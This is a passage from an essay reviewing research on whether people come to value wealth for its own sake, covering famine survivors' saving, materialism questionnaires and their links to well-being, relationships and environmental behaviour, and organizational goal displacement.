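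Kesternich and colleagues suggested that people with low incomes eat more as a precaution because they are at greater risk of going hungry again, but also took the results to show that early shocks can shape preferences. Neither interpretation is secure, because nobody asked the participants whether they expected another famine. A person who feared a shortage would also do better to store food than to eat more of it now, and the data do not show how much of the extra food people kept. They may have learned as children to finish whatever was in front of them, or they may buy better food because they remember how bad it used to be. In that case, they are buying food to enjoy it rather than to accumulate it.

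### Saving after China's Great Famine

The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed an estimated 30 million people in rural China. Chen and de la Rupelle (2016), in *The Great Famine and Household Saving in China*, compared how much rural households saved in 2002 across 122 counties. They had no reliable death rates for each county, so they estimated the famine's severity from the 1990 census by comparing the number of people born during the famine with the number born just before it. A relatively small number born during the famine indicated that many babies had died or few had been born.

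Households saved more where the famine had been worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in severity raised the saving rate by about 5 percentage points, and the average rate was 24%. This effect is much larger than the one Malmendier and Shen found for unemployment.

Counties that suffered badly may have differed from others long before the famine. To deal with this, Chen and de la Rupelle also used differences in severity traceable to weather and to wasteful irrigation projects that zealous local officials had ordered just before the famine, and the estimated effect got larger. This reduces the problem, but a county with zealous officials in 1958 may also have had bad government afterwards, which would give its people other reasons to save.

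Households whose oldest member was born after 1962 had not lived through the famine, yet they too saved more in the counties where it had been worst. Since they could not have formed the habit during the famine, their parents must have passed something on, or living in the same place must have had the same effect. In a 2012 survey, people from worse-hit counties were also more likely to name thrift as one of the five most important qualities for children to learn at home, and the link was stronger among those born before the famine.

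People who give that answer may value thrift because they think bad times will come again, rather than as an end in itself. Parents also teach children to brush their teeth, usually without valuing clean teeth for their own sake. Chen and de la Rupelle acknowledged that their data could not separate patience from prudence. They suspected that survivors remain afraid of hunger even when it has become very unlikely. If so, survivors are more like the person who panics at an empty shelf than like Boris.

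The poorest households responded most strongly to the severity of the famine. This fits a precautionary motive, because they have the least to fall back on. In Carroll's model of the rich, by contrast, a taste for wealth itself shows up mainly in people who already have plenty.

Stored food is closer to the cellar example. Li, Chen and Studnicka (2024), in *Have you eaten?*, found that Chinese households keep larger reserves of staple food if the head was born before or during the famine. But those heads are also older, and older people may keep more grain for other reasons. More than forty years after the famine, the provinces it hit harder still exported less food relative to other goods, though this could reflect the caution of officials as well as families.

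*Memory of famine* reports that households waste less food if the head experienced a more serious famine early in life, especially in adolescence. This is harder to explain by an expectation of future shortages, since finishing the last spoonful of rice does almost nothing to prepare a family for one. I suspect that habit, or a belief that waste is wrong, plays a larger part. The same households also tended to save more, which may have a different cause.

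Researchers could test whether fear of another famine leads survivors to store more food by asking how likely they think one is, then looking only at those who consider it practically impossible. If these survivors stored no more than neighbours of the same age, fear would explain why survivors in general store more. If they still stored more, that would suggest a habit, a feeling of panic, or that storing food had become an end in itself. Researchers could then see what these survivors do when an easier source of food becomes available. None of these famine studies has done this.

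### Childhood poverty and hoarding disorder

Frost and Gross (1993) found that people who hoarded were no more likely than others to say they had gone without things when they were young. This is evidence against the idea that going without makes people hoard, because if it did, people with hoarding disorder should often have grown up poor.

Landau and colleagues (2011) also found that people with hoarding disorder did not report more material deprivation than people with OCD or people with neither condition. They did report more traumatic and stressful events, and about half linked the start of their hoarding to stressful circumstances. So hardships other than material deprivation may contribute to hoarding. For example, a person who has lost a parent might keep objects because they feel dependable, which is one reason people who hoard give for keeping things.

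Both studies relied on people's memories of childhood. They also concerned ordinary poverty more than famine, so Jill's hunger may still have contributed to her full refrigerator. But her case doesn't show how common her history is, and plenty of people escape poverty without filling their homes with food.

Some psychologists have argued that a poor childhood discourages saving. According to life history theory, a framework from evolutionary biology, someone who grows up in a dangerous and unpredictable world may do better by taking risks and taking rewards early. In 2011 Griskevicius and colleagues reported that students from poorer backgrounds took more risks and became more impatient for money after a reminder of death, but the experiment had only 71 participants.

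*New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking* (Dolan, 2025) describes a much larger attempt to repeat it. Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker announced their methods in advance and recruited more than 1,000 American adults. Some read an article about threats to life, and others read about somebody who had lost their keys. All of them then chose between a sure sum and a gamble, and between money now and more money later.

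After reading an article about death, people who said they had grown up poorer took slightly more risks, making less than one extra risky choice out of seven. The article had no such effect on their patience overall, although younger participants showed a slight tendency in the expected direction. This result counts against the idea that early poverty makes people much more reckless or impatient when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show that they save more.

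### Insecure childhoods and the love of money

Questionnaires on materialism, the importance a person gives to money and possessions, might be better evidence of whether acquisition has become an end in itself, because they measure what people value and not only what they do. In 1995, Kasser and colleagues found that 18-year-olds who put financial success ahead of other goals tended to come from poorer families and to have less nurturing mothers. In 1997, Rindfleisch and colleagues found that young adults whose parents had separated or divorced were more materialistic than those from intact families.

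These are correlations, and parents who care a great deal about money might both pass that on to their children and be less warm towards them. Even if insecurity causes materialism, the young people may want money as a means. Suppose a girl's father leaves when she is ten, and her mother struggles to pay the rent. At 18 she says being rich matters more to her than almost anything else. She may mean that she never wants to depend on anyone again, and if so, she should care less about getting richer once she has a secure job and a year's rent in the bank.

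## Does putting wealth first make people less happy?

People who put wealth ahead of their other goals tend to be slightly less happy than people who don't. Psychologists have found this many times using questionnaires on materialism, but they disagree about whether materialism causes the difference. It is also hard to tell from the questionnaires whether anyone wants wealth for its own sake.

### Two questionnaires

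The Material Values Scale, which Richins and Dawson introduced in 1992, divides materialism into three parts. *Success* means treating possessions as a sign of achievement, *centrality* means giving acquisition a central place in life, and *happiness* means believing that possessions bring happiness. Wei and Guo (2026) used a version of the scale with Chinese students in *Materialism Profiles Across Levels of Subjective Family Economic Status*. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with statements about each part, for example that acquiring possessions is among life's greatest achievements (success), that they enjoy spending money on impractical things (centrality), and that owning certain things they lacked would improve their lives (happiness).

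Someone who thinks a new car would improve her life wants the car as a means. Simmel's miser would deny that a new car would improve his life, and he would certainly deny that he enjoys spending. The statement about achievement comes closer to describing acquisition as an end, but a person might value possessions only because they prove to others that she has done well. The scale could therefore give a low score to a miser and a high score to someone who wants things only for what they bring.

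Many psychologists understand materialism in terms of why people pursue wealth. *Materialistic value orientation and wellbeing* (Dittmar and Isham, 2022) describes materialistic people as seeking money and goods to gain an attractive image, status and happiness. By this definition, a rich person who did not pursue wealth for those rewards is not materialistic.

The other main questionnaire is the Aspiration Index (Kasser and Ryan, 1993), in which people rate the importance of various life goals. *Extrinsic aspirations* are goals of wealth, fame and image, while *intrinsic aspirations* include personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and health. A woman who wants to be rich so she can retire early may give wealth the same rating as a woman who just wants to be rich, so this questionnaire cannot separate means from ends either. But it also measures other goals, so researchers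 can see whether wealth ranks above them. *Materialism and Living Well* (Kasser, 2018) defines materialism in this relative way, as the importance of money, possessions, image and status compared with a person's other aims.

### How strong is the link?

*The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (2014), by Helga Dittmar and three colleagues, pooled 753 results from 259 separate samples. Materialistic values and beliefs had a correlation of −0.19 with well-being. For measures of how much people cared about money alone, the correlation was only −0.08 to −0.11.

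A correlation of −0.19 is modest. If researchers split people at the midpoint on both materialism and well-being, about 56 of every 100 people in the more materialistic half would be in the less happy half, compared with 50 if there were no link. For an emphasis on money alone, the figure would be about 53. So the questions that come closest to measuring a love of money for its own sake have the weakest link with unhappiness.

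The link also varied with the kind of well-being. It was weakest for life satisfaction and negative feelings, at −0.13 to −0.15, and strongest for poor opinions of oneself and for risky health and consumer behaviour, at −0.28 to −0.44. Some of this may arise because the questions overlap. For example, a compulsive buyer is likely to agree that she enjoys spending on impractical things, and a person unhappy with her life can more easily think of possessions that would improve it.

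Some materialistic people report fairly high well-being. *The dual model of materialism* cites research in which materialistic people who bought luxury products reported greater well-being than those who didn't. Dittmar and Isham note that in the 2014 meta-analysis, the link between materialism and lower well-being was weaker among people whose surroundings favour materialism, such as business students and marketing managers. The correlation was −0.19 in samples where nobody studied or worked in such a place, and −0.12 where everybody did.

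### Wanting wealth too, or wanting it most

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave et al., 2022) pooled 105 studies of 70,110 people who had filled in the Aspiration Index. Overall, extrinsic aspirations had no significant correlation with well-being (0.02), but this average combined two very different ways of scoring the answers.

The simple method averages a person's ratings of wealth, fame and image. The other method subtracts the person's average rating of all seven goals from that result, to measure how far extrinsic goals predominate. Karl's averages in this table come from an example by Bradshaw and colleagues, and the other two people are invented for comparison.

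| | Extrinsic goals | Intrinsic goals | All seven goals | Predominance of extrinsic goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Karl | 6 | 3.5 | 4.57 | 1.43 |
| Lena | 4 | 1.5 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

Mei and Karl care equally about wealth, fame and image, but Mei cares just as much about growth, friends, community and health. If wealth is an end for her, it seems to be one she has added to her others. Karl ranks wealth, fame and image above his other goals, so they may outweigh those goals when he has to choose.

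When researchers used simple scores, people with stronger extrinsic aspirations were very slightly happier, with a correlation of 0.07. When they measured predominance, the correlation was −0.22, a medium-sized effect by the usual standards of psychology. For wealth alone, the figures were 0.03 and −0.16. So it seems people can want wealth a great deal without being less happy, as long as they want other things as much.

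This is the most relevant result in the literature for distinguishing added ends from outweighed ones, but the −0.22 comes from only 14 studies, with 2,216 of the 70,110 people, nearly all of them in North America. People can also rate one goal above another without giving the other up, as Karl would if he rated fame above friendship but never missed a friend's birthday.

The scoring is also a problem. With three extrinsic goals and four intrinsic ones, the predominance score is always four sevenths of the gap between a person's extrinsic and intrinsic averages. It therefore rises if someone cares more about wealth, fame and image, or less about everything else. Lena gets the same score as Karl even though she doesn't care much about anything. She may be depressed, which often makes people lose interest in their friends and plans.

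A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Bradshaw and colleagues found that simple scores for intrinsic goals had a correlation of 0.26 with well-being. Suppose that people's extrinsic and intrinsic averages vary by the same amount and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other. The gap between them then has this correlation with well-being:

(0.07 − 0.26) / √(2 − 2*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the result is −0.19, close to the −0.22 the researchers found. The predominance of extrinsic goals could therefore correlate with unhappiness even if wanting wealth did no harm, because people who care about friendship and growth tend to be happier. The calculation doesn't show that wanting wealth is harmless, because it might lead people to care less about their friends.

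### Does materialism come before unhappiness?

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by following people over time. Tim Kasser and colleagues published three such studies in 2014. Two followed young American adults, one for twelve years and the other for two, and the third followed Icelandic adults for six months. In all three, people's well-being tended to improve as money became less important to them relative to other goals, and to decline as it became more important.

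This doesn't seem to be only because they cared more about other things. In the twelve-year study, changes in how much people valued money predicted changes in their psychological problems, but changes in how much they valued friendship, their community and self-acceptance did not. Even so, this doesn't show that one change caused the other. A young man who finds a job he likes might become happier and, for the same reason, worry less about getting rich.

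The same researchers ran an experiment with American adolescents. Among the most materialistic, those who took part in a programme that reduced their materialism gained self-esteem over the following months compared with a control group. This is better evidence that materialism does some harm, though the programme might have raised their self-esteem in other ways too. It changed their attitudes to spending but not to saving, so we can learn little from it about people who love to accumulate money.

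Esther Jaspers and colleagues used a stricter method in *Materialism and life satisfaction relations between and within people over time* (2023), separating differences between people from changes within each person. Suppose Ruth and Tom fill in three yearly surveys. Ruth scores 2, 3 and 2 on materialism and rates her life 8 out of 10 every time. Tom scores 4, 5 and 4 and always rates his life 6. Tom is more materialistic and less satisfied than Ruth, which is a *between-person* difference. But neither became less satisfied after their materialism rose, so there is no sign of a *within-person* effect.

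Jaspers and colleagues surveyed 6,551 people three times over three years. A conventional analysis, which mixes differences between people with changes within each person, suggested that materialism and low life satisfaction each led to the other. When the researchers separated the two, they found the link mainly between people. A person's life satisfaction did not fall after she became more materialistic than usual, but when it did fall, she later believed more strongly that possessions would make her happy.

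This is good evidence against the idea that becoming more materialistic one year makes a person unhappy the next, but weaker evidence about the effects of materialism over a lifetime. If materialism had been making Tom unhappy since he was 18, both his scores might have settled long before the first survey, and the harm would show up only as a steady difference between him and Ruth.

Other within-person results are less reassuring. In a three-wave survey of 1,841 Chilean workers, those who put money, fame and image further ahead of their other work goals were more likely to be burnt out later. This held both when comparing different workers and when following the same workers over time. Burnout is much narrower than life satisfaction, which may explain the difference. The questionnaires may matter too. Kasser's team and the researchers in Chile measured how important money was relative to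 other goals, while Jaspers and colleagues measured how much people saw possessions as a sign of success, as central to their lives and as a source of happiness. A person who starts to care less about her friendships will score as more materialistic on a relative measure even if she wants no more money than before.

Wei and Guo followed 1,641 vocational students for six months. Highly materialistic students later had more symptoms of depression than the least materialistic ones, even after accounting for their initial symptoms. The difference was about half a standard deviation, though most students had few symptoms, and it was similar whether students thought their families were poor or comfortable. Differences in life satisfaction were not statistically significant in the main comparison. Unlike Jaspers and colleagues, Wei and Guo could not separate each student's usual level from temporary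 changes, because they had only two surveys. They also lost more than half of the eligible students before the second survey.

### Experiments with luxury goods

Experimenters have also tried to make people more materialistic for a few minutes. Moldes and Ku (2020), in *Materialistic cues make us miserable*, pooled 27 such experiments with 3,649 participants. Some experiments measured participants' own well-being, and others measured their behaviour towards society. In one, 50 American students rated pictures of either luxury goods or natural scenes. In another, interviewers stopped people outside a luxury shop and had them face either a Prada window or an ordinary building.

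Average well-being was 0.39 standard deviations lower among participants who saw materialistic cues than in the control group. The typical person who saw the cues had lower well-being than about 65% of the control group. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, earlier unhappiness is unlikely to explain the difference.

But the experiments counted many things as "well-being", including feeling worse off than others, worrying about one's body and spending too much. Only three measured life satisfaction, which fell by 0.49, 0.28 and 0.10 standard deviations. More than a third of the experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect of typical size. Pictures of nature might also have cheered up the comparison groups that saw them, which would make luxury goods look more depressing than they are.

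Moldes and Ku favour the explanation that luxury goods remind people of standards they cannot meet. Such reminders should have affected people's opinions of themselves most strongly, but the effect on their relationships with others was, if anything, larger.

None of this requires anyone to want wealth for its own sake. A woman who feels poor when she looks at a Prada window may want the handbag to impress her colleagues, or may not want it at all. The experiments show that reminders of wealth can briefly make people feel worse, but they do not show what happens to someone who has come to love money over thirty years. Such a person might feel better looking at the window because she could afford everything in it.

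### Why might the two go together?

One explanation comes from self-determination theory, the psychological theory behind the Aspiration Index. It holds that everyone needs *autonomy* (acting by one's own choice), *competence* (feeling capable) and *relatedness* (feeling close to others). Chasing wealth, fame and image satisfies these needs poorly and takes time from activities that would satisfy them better. For example, the woman who works every Saturday instead of visiting her sister might become lonely.

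People with materialistic values report that these needs are less well met. Dittmar and colleagues found signs in their meta-analysis that this helps explain the link with low well-being, and Kasser's team found the same in their two-year study. *Materialism and Subjective Well-Being Among Chinese Higher Vocational College Students* (Wei, Miao and Guo, 2026) reports that unmet needs partly accounted for both lower life satisfaction and more symptoms of depression among 4,012 students. This survey appears to belong to the same project as Wei and Guo's, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

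Wei and colleagues asked about everything at the same time, so low spirits might have made students feel less capable and less close to others, rather than the reverse. Many psychologists also count unmet needs as part of low well-being, which makes it hard to treat them as a separate cause. Bradshaw and colleagues, for example, included how well these needs were met among their measures of well-being.

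The theory also predicts that achieving extrinsic goals won't help much. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a study by Niemiec and others of students who pursued mainly intrinsic or mainly extrinsic goals. After two years, both groups were equally likely to have achieved their goals, but only those who achieved intrinsic goals were better off. That counts against the idea that materialistic people are unhappy only because they fail to get rich. However, when researchers used simple scores, people who said they had already attained their extrinsic goals tended to be happier, with a correlation of 0.21.

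A second explanation is that people become materialistic because they are unhappy. *Buying to Blunt Negative Feelings* (Donnelly, Ksendzova and colleagues, 2016) presents materialism as a way of escaping from oneself. Dittmar and Isham cite studies in which loneliness, fear and conflict between parents made people more materialistic. They describe a vicious cycle in which insecure people turn to possessions, feel no better or feel worse, and turn to possessions again.

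Jaspers and colleagues found better support for the first half of that cycle than for the second. People whose life satisfaction fell put more faith in possessions, but their materialism did not then lower their life satisfaction. These people seem to want possessions as a means of feeling better, like the compulsive buyer who puts shoes in her basket after a quarrel.

The third possibility is that lasting traits or circumstances produce both materialism and unhappiness. Someone who worries a lot might want more money because she fears being poor, and the worry might also make her less happy. Becoming less materialistic might then not make her any happier. This would explain why Jaspers and colleagues found the link mainly when comparing different people, rather than the same person over time, though they did not identify any trait responsible for it.

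Donnelly and colleagues list several other possible explanations. Materialistic people might expect too much from their purchases and be disappointed, or depend on other people's approval for their sense of identity. Shopping alone might also make them lonely. These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different people. There is fairly good evidence that unhappiness leads people to materialism. The evidence that materialism in turn makes them unhappy is mixed, and it mostly suggests that this happens because they neglect other goals.

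### Can a person be unhappy without having lost an end?

If the woman with $400,000 in the bank has stopped visiting her sister because of the fare and is unhappy, the most likely reason is that she misses her sister. She probably wouldn't miss her if she no longer cared about her. Her unhappiness is therefore evidence that she still values the visits as an end, but that saving money outweighs them.

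The explanation based on psychological needs has a similar implication. It assumes that materialistic people still need company, competence and freedom however much they chase money, and suffer without them. A need isn't quite the same as an end, since a person can need company without valuing it. But a lonely materialist who is glad when a friend calls evidently still values company.

A man who had lost every end except money might be content. Simmel's miser enjoys his hoard, wants nothing it could buy and misses nobody. If he rated his life 9 out of 10, a study of well-being would count him as unharmed by wealth. Mill could reply that the miser is happy and so has what matters most. But anyone who thinks that friendship matters apart from the pleasure it brings will say that the miser has lost something, even though he doesn't feel it.

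Unhappiness by itself can also make people stop caring about things they valued. If Lena is depressed, she may have stopped caring about her friends for reasons unrelated to money, and her rating of wealth may have fallen more slowly than her other ratings. A survey would then show that she is unhappy and puts wealth first. It could easily look as if pursuing money had made her stop caring about everything else, even though she cares less about money than she used to.

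## Do people who value wealth more care less about other things?

People who put more weight on wealth tend to do a little less for the environment and to have somewhat worse relationships. The evidence that the desire for wealth conflicts with concern for other people, as many psychologists think, is weaker than it looks. Some ways of scoring goals make them appear opposed even when they aren't, and many studies measure what people do or how lonely they are, not how much they care.

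### A map of goals

For *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures* (2005), Grouzet, Kasser and colleagues sorted 57 goals into 11 kinds and asked 1,854 students to rate the importance of each goal from 1 to 9. The financial success goals included "I will be financially successful", and the community feeling goals included "I will assist people who need it, asking nothing in return".

The researchers then used the ratings to map the goals. They placed two goals close together if students who cared about one also tended to care about the other, and far apart if they didn't. A computer adjusted the positions until the distances fit the ratings as closely as possible. The goals formed a rough circle. In a second analysis, they assumed that the correlation between two goals depends only on the angle between them, and estimated each goal's position on the circle.

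Financial success lay 168 degrees from community feeling, almost directly opposite. The arrangement was much the same in rich and poor countries, but in poorer ones financial success was closer to health and safety, presumably because money there more often pays for necessities.

Grouzet and colleagues counted two goals as conflicting when they were farther apart than the average pair, so a conflict between wealth and community doesn't show that students who want to be rich care less about helping people. Suppose wealth and fame have a correlation of 0.7, fame and community 0.5, and wealth and community 0.2. Wealth and community would count as conflicting because their correlation is below average, even though students who valued wealth more would also tend to value community more.

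Something like this seems to happen with real ratings. Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan (2019), in *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations*, point out that the circle doesn't show whether the correlation between two distant goals is negative. They surveyed about 540 Americans in two samples and reported the raw correlations. The table lists these beside the angles Grouzet and colleagues estimated.

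| Goal | Angle from financial success | Correlation with financial success, first sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 42° | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pleasure | 46° | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Physical health | 74° | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Close relationships | 105° | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Spirituality | 143° | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Helping the community | 168° | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The correlations are weaker on the side of the circle opposite wealth, but none is negative. Americans who cared more about money also cared slightly more about their community and friends.

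Wanting power may be different from wanting wealth. Martela and colleagues measured the desire for power with statements about, for example, wanting to be obeyed. In their second sample, people who wanted power cared somewhat less about close relationships, after the researchers controlled for all the other goals. Someone like Stillman, the financier who said he had wanted power and not money, may therefore care less about close relationships than someone who just wants to be rich.

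### Subtracting the average

The positive correlations could also be misleading. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, which makes any two goals look more compatible than they are. Researchers often deal with this by *centring*, or subtracting each person's average rating from each of her ratings. The predominance scores for wealth, fame and image were calculated this way.

Centring has a side effect. If a person rates *k* goals, her centred scores always add up to zero, so she can't score above her own average on one goal without scoring below it on another. Suppose that each score varies across people by the same amount, with variance σ², and that the average correlation between scores is *r*. A sum that is always zero has no variance, so:

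*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ² = 0, and therefore *r* = −1/(*k* − 1)

With seven goals, the average correlation has to be about −0.17, whatever people think about money or friendship.

Suppose that at 30, the woman who saves $20,000 a year rates seven goals and gives each a 6. At 60 she gives wealth a 9 and the others a 6 again. Her average has gone up from 6 to 6.43, so her centred score for friendship has dropped from 0 to −0.43. She cares about her friends as much as ever, but the centred scores make it look as if she cares less.

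Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined ratings of ten basic values, such as power, security and benevolence. Before centring, 76% to 100% of the correlations among the values were positive, depending on the sample. They also cite a review of 60 studies in which people who valued power tended to be less agreeable. The correlation was −0.57 in studies that centred the ratings and −0.25 in those that did not.

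There is still a good argument for centring. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who devised the theory behind those ten values, argues that people's behaviour depends on trade-offs, so a value's importance relative to the others matters. Centring is therefore reasonable if we want to know whether wealth outweighs a person's other ends. It doesn't help us find out whether she has stopped caring about one of them, because her centred score for a goal can fall while she cares about it as much as before. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* argues that centring ratings and leaving them uncentred can both introduce bias, but a small simulation suggests that centring tends to add bias when people who care about one value also care about the others.

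### Concern for the environment

Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) pooled 13 samples in *The relationship between materialistic values and environmental attitudes and behaviors*. More materialistic people had less favourable attitudes to protecting the environment (a correlation of −0.22) and behaved in less environmentally friendly ways (−0.24). Both links are slightly stronger than the one between materialism and lower well-being.

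Centring can't explain all of this. In the three of the nine samples with behaviour data where materialism was scored relative to other goals, the correlations averaged about −0.29. They still averaged about −0.22 in the other six.

It is less clear that materialistic people care less about the environment. In a sample of 259 Chileans, materialism was correlated with slightly better environmental attitudes (0.09) but worse behaviour (−0.33). Among 949 Britons, the link was also much weaker for attitudes (−0.14) than for behaviour (−0.32). Materialistic people may value the environment about as much as others do but act on it less, as one would expect if they cared about the environment but cared more about other things. But student samples tended to show stronger links with attitudes, and one common questionnaire partly measures factual beliefs, such as whether people have exaggerated the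 ecological crisis, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone cares less.

The results are also better evidence about people who like to buy things than about people who like to accumulate money. A miser who heats one room and never flies does little damage to the environment, even if he cares little about it.

### Friends and family

*Breaking the Loop* (Moldes, Zaleskiewicz and Gąsiorowska, 2024) pooled 72 studies of 44,376 people and found that more materialistic people tended to have poorer social lives. For example, they were lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships. The correlation was −0.18, and it was a little stronger among children and adolescents than among adults.

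Nearly all the data were correlational, so Moldes and colleagues could record only which direction of cause the original researchers had in mind, not which direction is correct. A few experiments provide better evidence. People who were temporarily made more materialistic had lower social well-being, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of −0.31. People who were made to feel lonely or excluded became more materialistic, with an effect of −0.25 on the same scale. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Each figure comes from only six or seven small studies, with about 600 people in total.

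Outside the laboratory, loneliness may affect materialism more than materialism affects loneliness. Moldes and colleagues cite a study by Rik Pieters that followed people over time and found this pattern.

This evidence doesn't show that materialistic people stop caring about their friends, since lonely people usually still want company. Because the review was about the quality of people's relationships, it left out studies of how much they want company. Those studies would be needed to tell whether materialistic people have stopped valuing company or still value it but put wealth first. According to one explanation that Moldes and colleagues discuss, materialistic people expect more from those close to them, and quarrels arise because they want their partners to be more ambitious and attractive. Such demands suggest that they haven't lost interest in their partners.

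### Reminders of money

For several years, the most striking evidence that money and kindness conflict came from experiments on *money priming*, in which people see or handle something that reminds them of money. In 2006 Kathleen Vohs and two colleagues reported nine of these experiments. People who had unscrambled phrases about money or seen banknotes on a screen saver behaved more independently and less helpfully. They picked up fewer of the pencils another person had dropped in one experiment and gave less to a student fund in another.

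In 2013 Vohs, Eugene Caruso and two colleagues reported that reminders of money also changed people's political views. Large replications tested this finding first. The Many Labs project repeated one of the experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found essentially no effect. Rohrer and colleagues repeated four experiments in 2015 and found no effect in any of them. In 2017 Caruso, who had led the political research, and two other colleagues tested five kinds of reminder on more than 4,600 people. Four made people think about money, but none consistently changed how self-sufficient they felt or anything else the researchers measured.

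These replications concentrated on political views, self-sufficiency and persistence, so they did not directly refute the result with the pencils. But that result came from similar methods and small samples, so it would be unwise to rely on it now. The evidence still shows that a picture of banknotes brings money to mind, but that was never in dispute. Moldes and colleagues excluded money priming from their review, so the failed replications don't directly undermine their figures. But many experiments on materialism also use brief cues and small samples, and they deserve some of the same caution.

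Even if the effect had been reliable, it would have shown only that thinking about money can distract people from helping for a few minutes. A generous person who has just worked out her tax bill may not stop to help pick up spilled pencils.

### Are rich people less generous?

Some early experiments suggested that richer people are less generous and less honest, but two attempts to replicate one well-known set of results failed. Most later studies have found that richer people are, if anything, more generous. Comparing them fairly with poorer people is hard, because giving away €20 reduces a rich person's comfort less. In surveys, rich people may also exaggerate how much they give.

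Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided both problems by deliberately misdelivering letters in a Dutch city. Experimenters in the mail company's uniform delivered them to 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with an average of about €27,000. Each envelope was thin enough to read through and contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson. It also held €5 or €20, either in cash or on a bank transfer card that only the grandson could use.

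Rich households returned 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. Poor people's need for cash doesn't fully explain the gap, because rich households also returned more of the transfer cards (86% versus 48%), which were worthless to whoever found them. Poor households returned fewer letters as the weeks passed after payday, which suggests money worries left them less able to deal with other people's post. After allowing for this and for the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card.

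The researchers also wrote to other households and offered €20 for posting an envelope. Rich households posted 69% of these envelopes, a lower rate than for the transfer cards, which benefited a stranger. They may have distrusted the offer, but they don't seem strongly driven to gain another €20.

The researchers changed their conclusion about the cause of the gap. An earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, concluded that rich and poor people cared equally about others after accounting for the pressures of poverty and how much each needed the money. In the later version, they say they cannot identify the reason from the data, but neither version suggests that rich people care less about others.

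Having wealth is not the same as valuing it, though. Some of the poor households may care more about money than the rich ones, some of whom may have inherited theirs and hardly think about it. To test whether valuing wealth makes people less helpful, researchers would have to measure how much each person values it, repeat the experiment with misdelivered letters, and compare people who have similar amounts of wealth.

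### Time, values or temperament?

Suppose the woman is now 60, works every Saturday and visits her sister once a year. She may still love her sister but have no time to visit more often. She may have come to care less about her sister as she came to care more about money. Or the two may never have been close, in which case saving didn't weaken their relationship.

We can't tell these explanations apart from a single survey at 60. It would help to know how much she cared about her sister at 30, and what she does when her employer gives her a month of Saturdays off on full pay. If she spends them with her sister, she had been short of time. If she was devoted to her sister at 30 but now spends those Saturdays at home, her values have probably changed.

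Most of the evidence on friendship and the environment comes from single surveys. It fits all three explanations, and more than one may be true. Materialistic people might have been less warm or less interested in nature to begin with.

### Following the same people

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, comes closest to showing that values themselves change. Its four studies measured the same people's values more than once, beginning with 811 secondary school students in Germany and neighbouring countries. When one value became more important to a person, similar values tended to become slightly more important and opposing values less important. Schwartz's system places power and achievement opposite concern for other people and for nature, and Hurst and colleagues cite research that places materialism next to those first two values.

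Bardi and colleagues suggest how this might happen. A person who holds two opposing values keeps having to choose between them, and each choice is uncomfortable. Eventually she makes life easier by caring less about one of them. Every Friday, for example, the woman has to choose between a day's pay and her sister. After a few hundred Fridays, she may find it less painful to decide that she and her sister were never very close. If so, she could gradually go from valuing her sister less than money to not valuing her at all.

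An experiment also supports this. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues found that when they changed the importance people gave to one set of values, compatible values became more important and opposing ones less so. This shows that changing some values can change others, at least briefly, but not that the effect lasts for years.

This evidence does not establish that a growing love of wealth pushes out other ends. Schwartz's value of power covers authority over people as well as wealth, and a person can rate concern for others lower without caring any less about her own sister. Centring can also distort measurements of change, as it did for the woman whose friendship score fell while her friendships stayed the same. And some evidence describes groups rather than individuals. In a study by Krishnan that Bardi and colleagues discuss, business students on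 average came to value their own success more and kindness less, but the students who came to value success more may not be the ones who came to value kindness less.

Most studies that focus on money have not examined whether people who value it more care less about other things. Kasser's twelve-year study recorded changes in how much people valued money and friendship, but used them mainly to explain well-being. Jaspers and colleagues tracked materialism and life satisfaction, but not what else people cared about.

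A better study would ask the same people every few years how much they care about money and about particular things in their lives, such as a sister or a garden, without subtracting each person's average rating. It would also record how many hours they work and why they want the money, and sometimes offer them a free chance to enjoy one of those other things. The order of events would matter most. If a woman's love of money grew first, and some years later she began turning down free train tickets to her sister's house, her love of money would be a plausible cause. If she lost interest in her sister first, she would be more like Simmel's old miser, who turned to money after his other pleasures had faded.

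## Do organizations that build up money and staff lose their original purpose?

Some organizations drift away from what their founders wanted. In the best-known cases, though, they mostly compromised their purpose or found a new one after achieving it, and there is little sign that the people running them stopped caring about the original one. Sociologists call it *goal displacement* when an organization's means, such as its rules, funds or survival, replace its stated goals, and *goal succession* when an organization adopts a new goal because it has achieved the old one or can no longer reach it.

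An organization has no desires apart from those of the people in it, so its goals can change without anyone coming to value a means, such as money, for its own sake. Suppose the treasurer of a dog shelter builds up a large reserve because he is afraid of being blamed for a deficit. The shelter now turns away dogs it could afford to feed. Building the reserve has displaced the shelter's purpose, even though the treasurer loves dogs and would be delighted if another shelter took them in.

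### Salaries, rules and bargains

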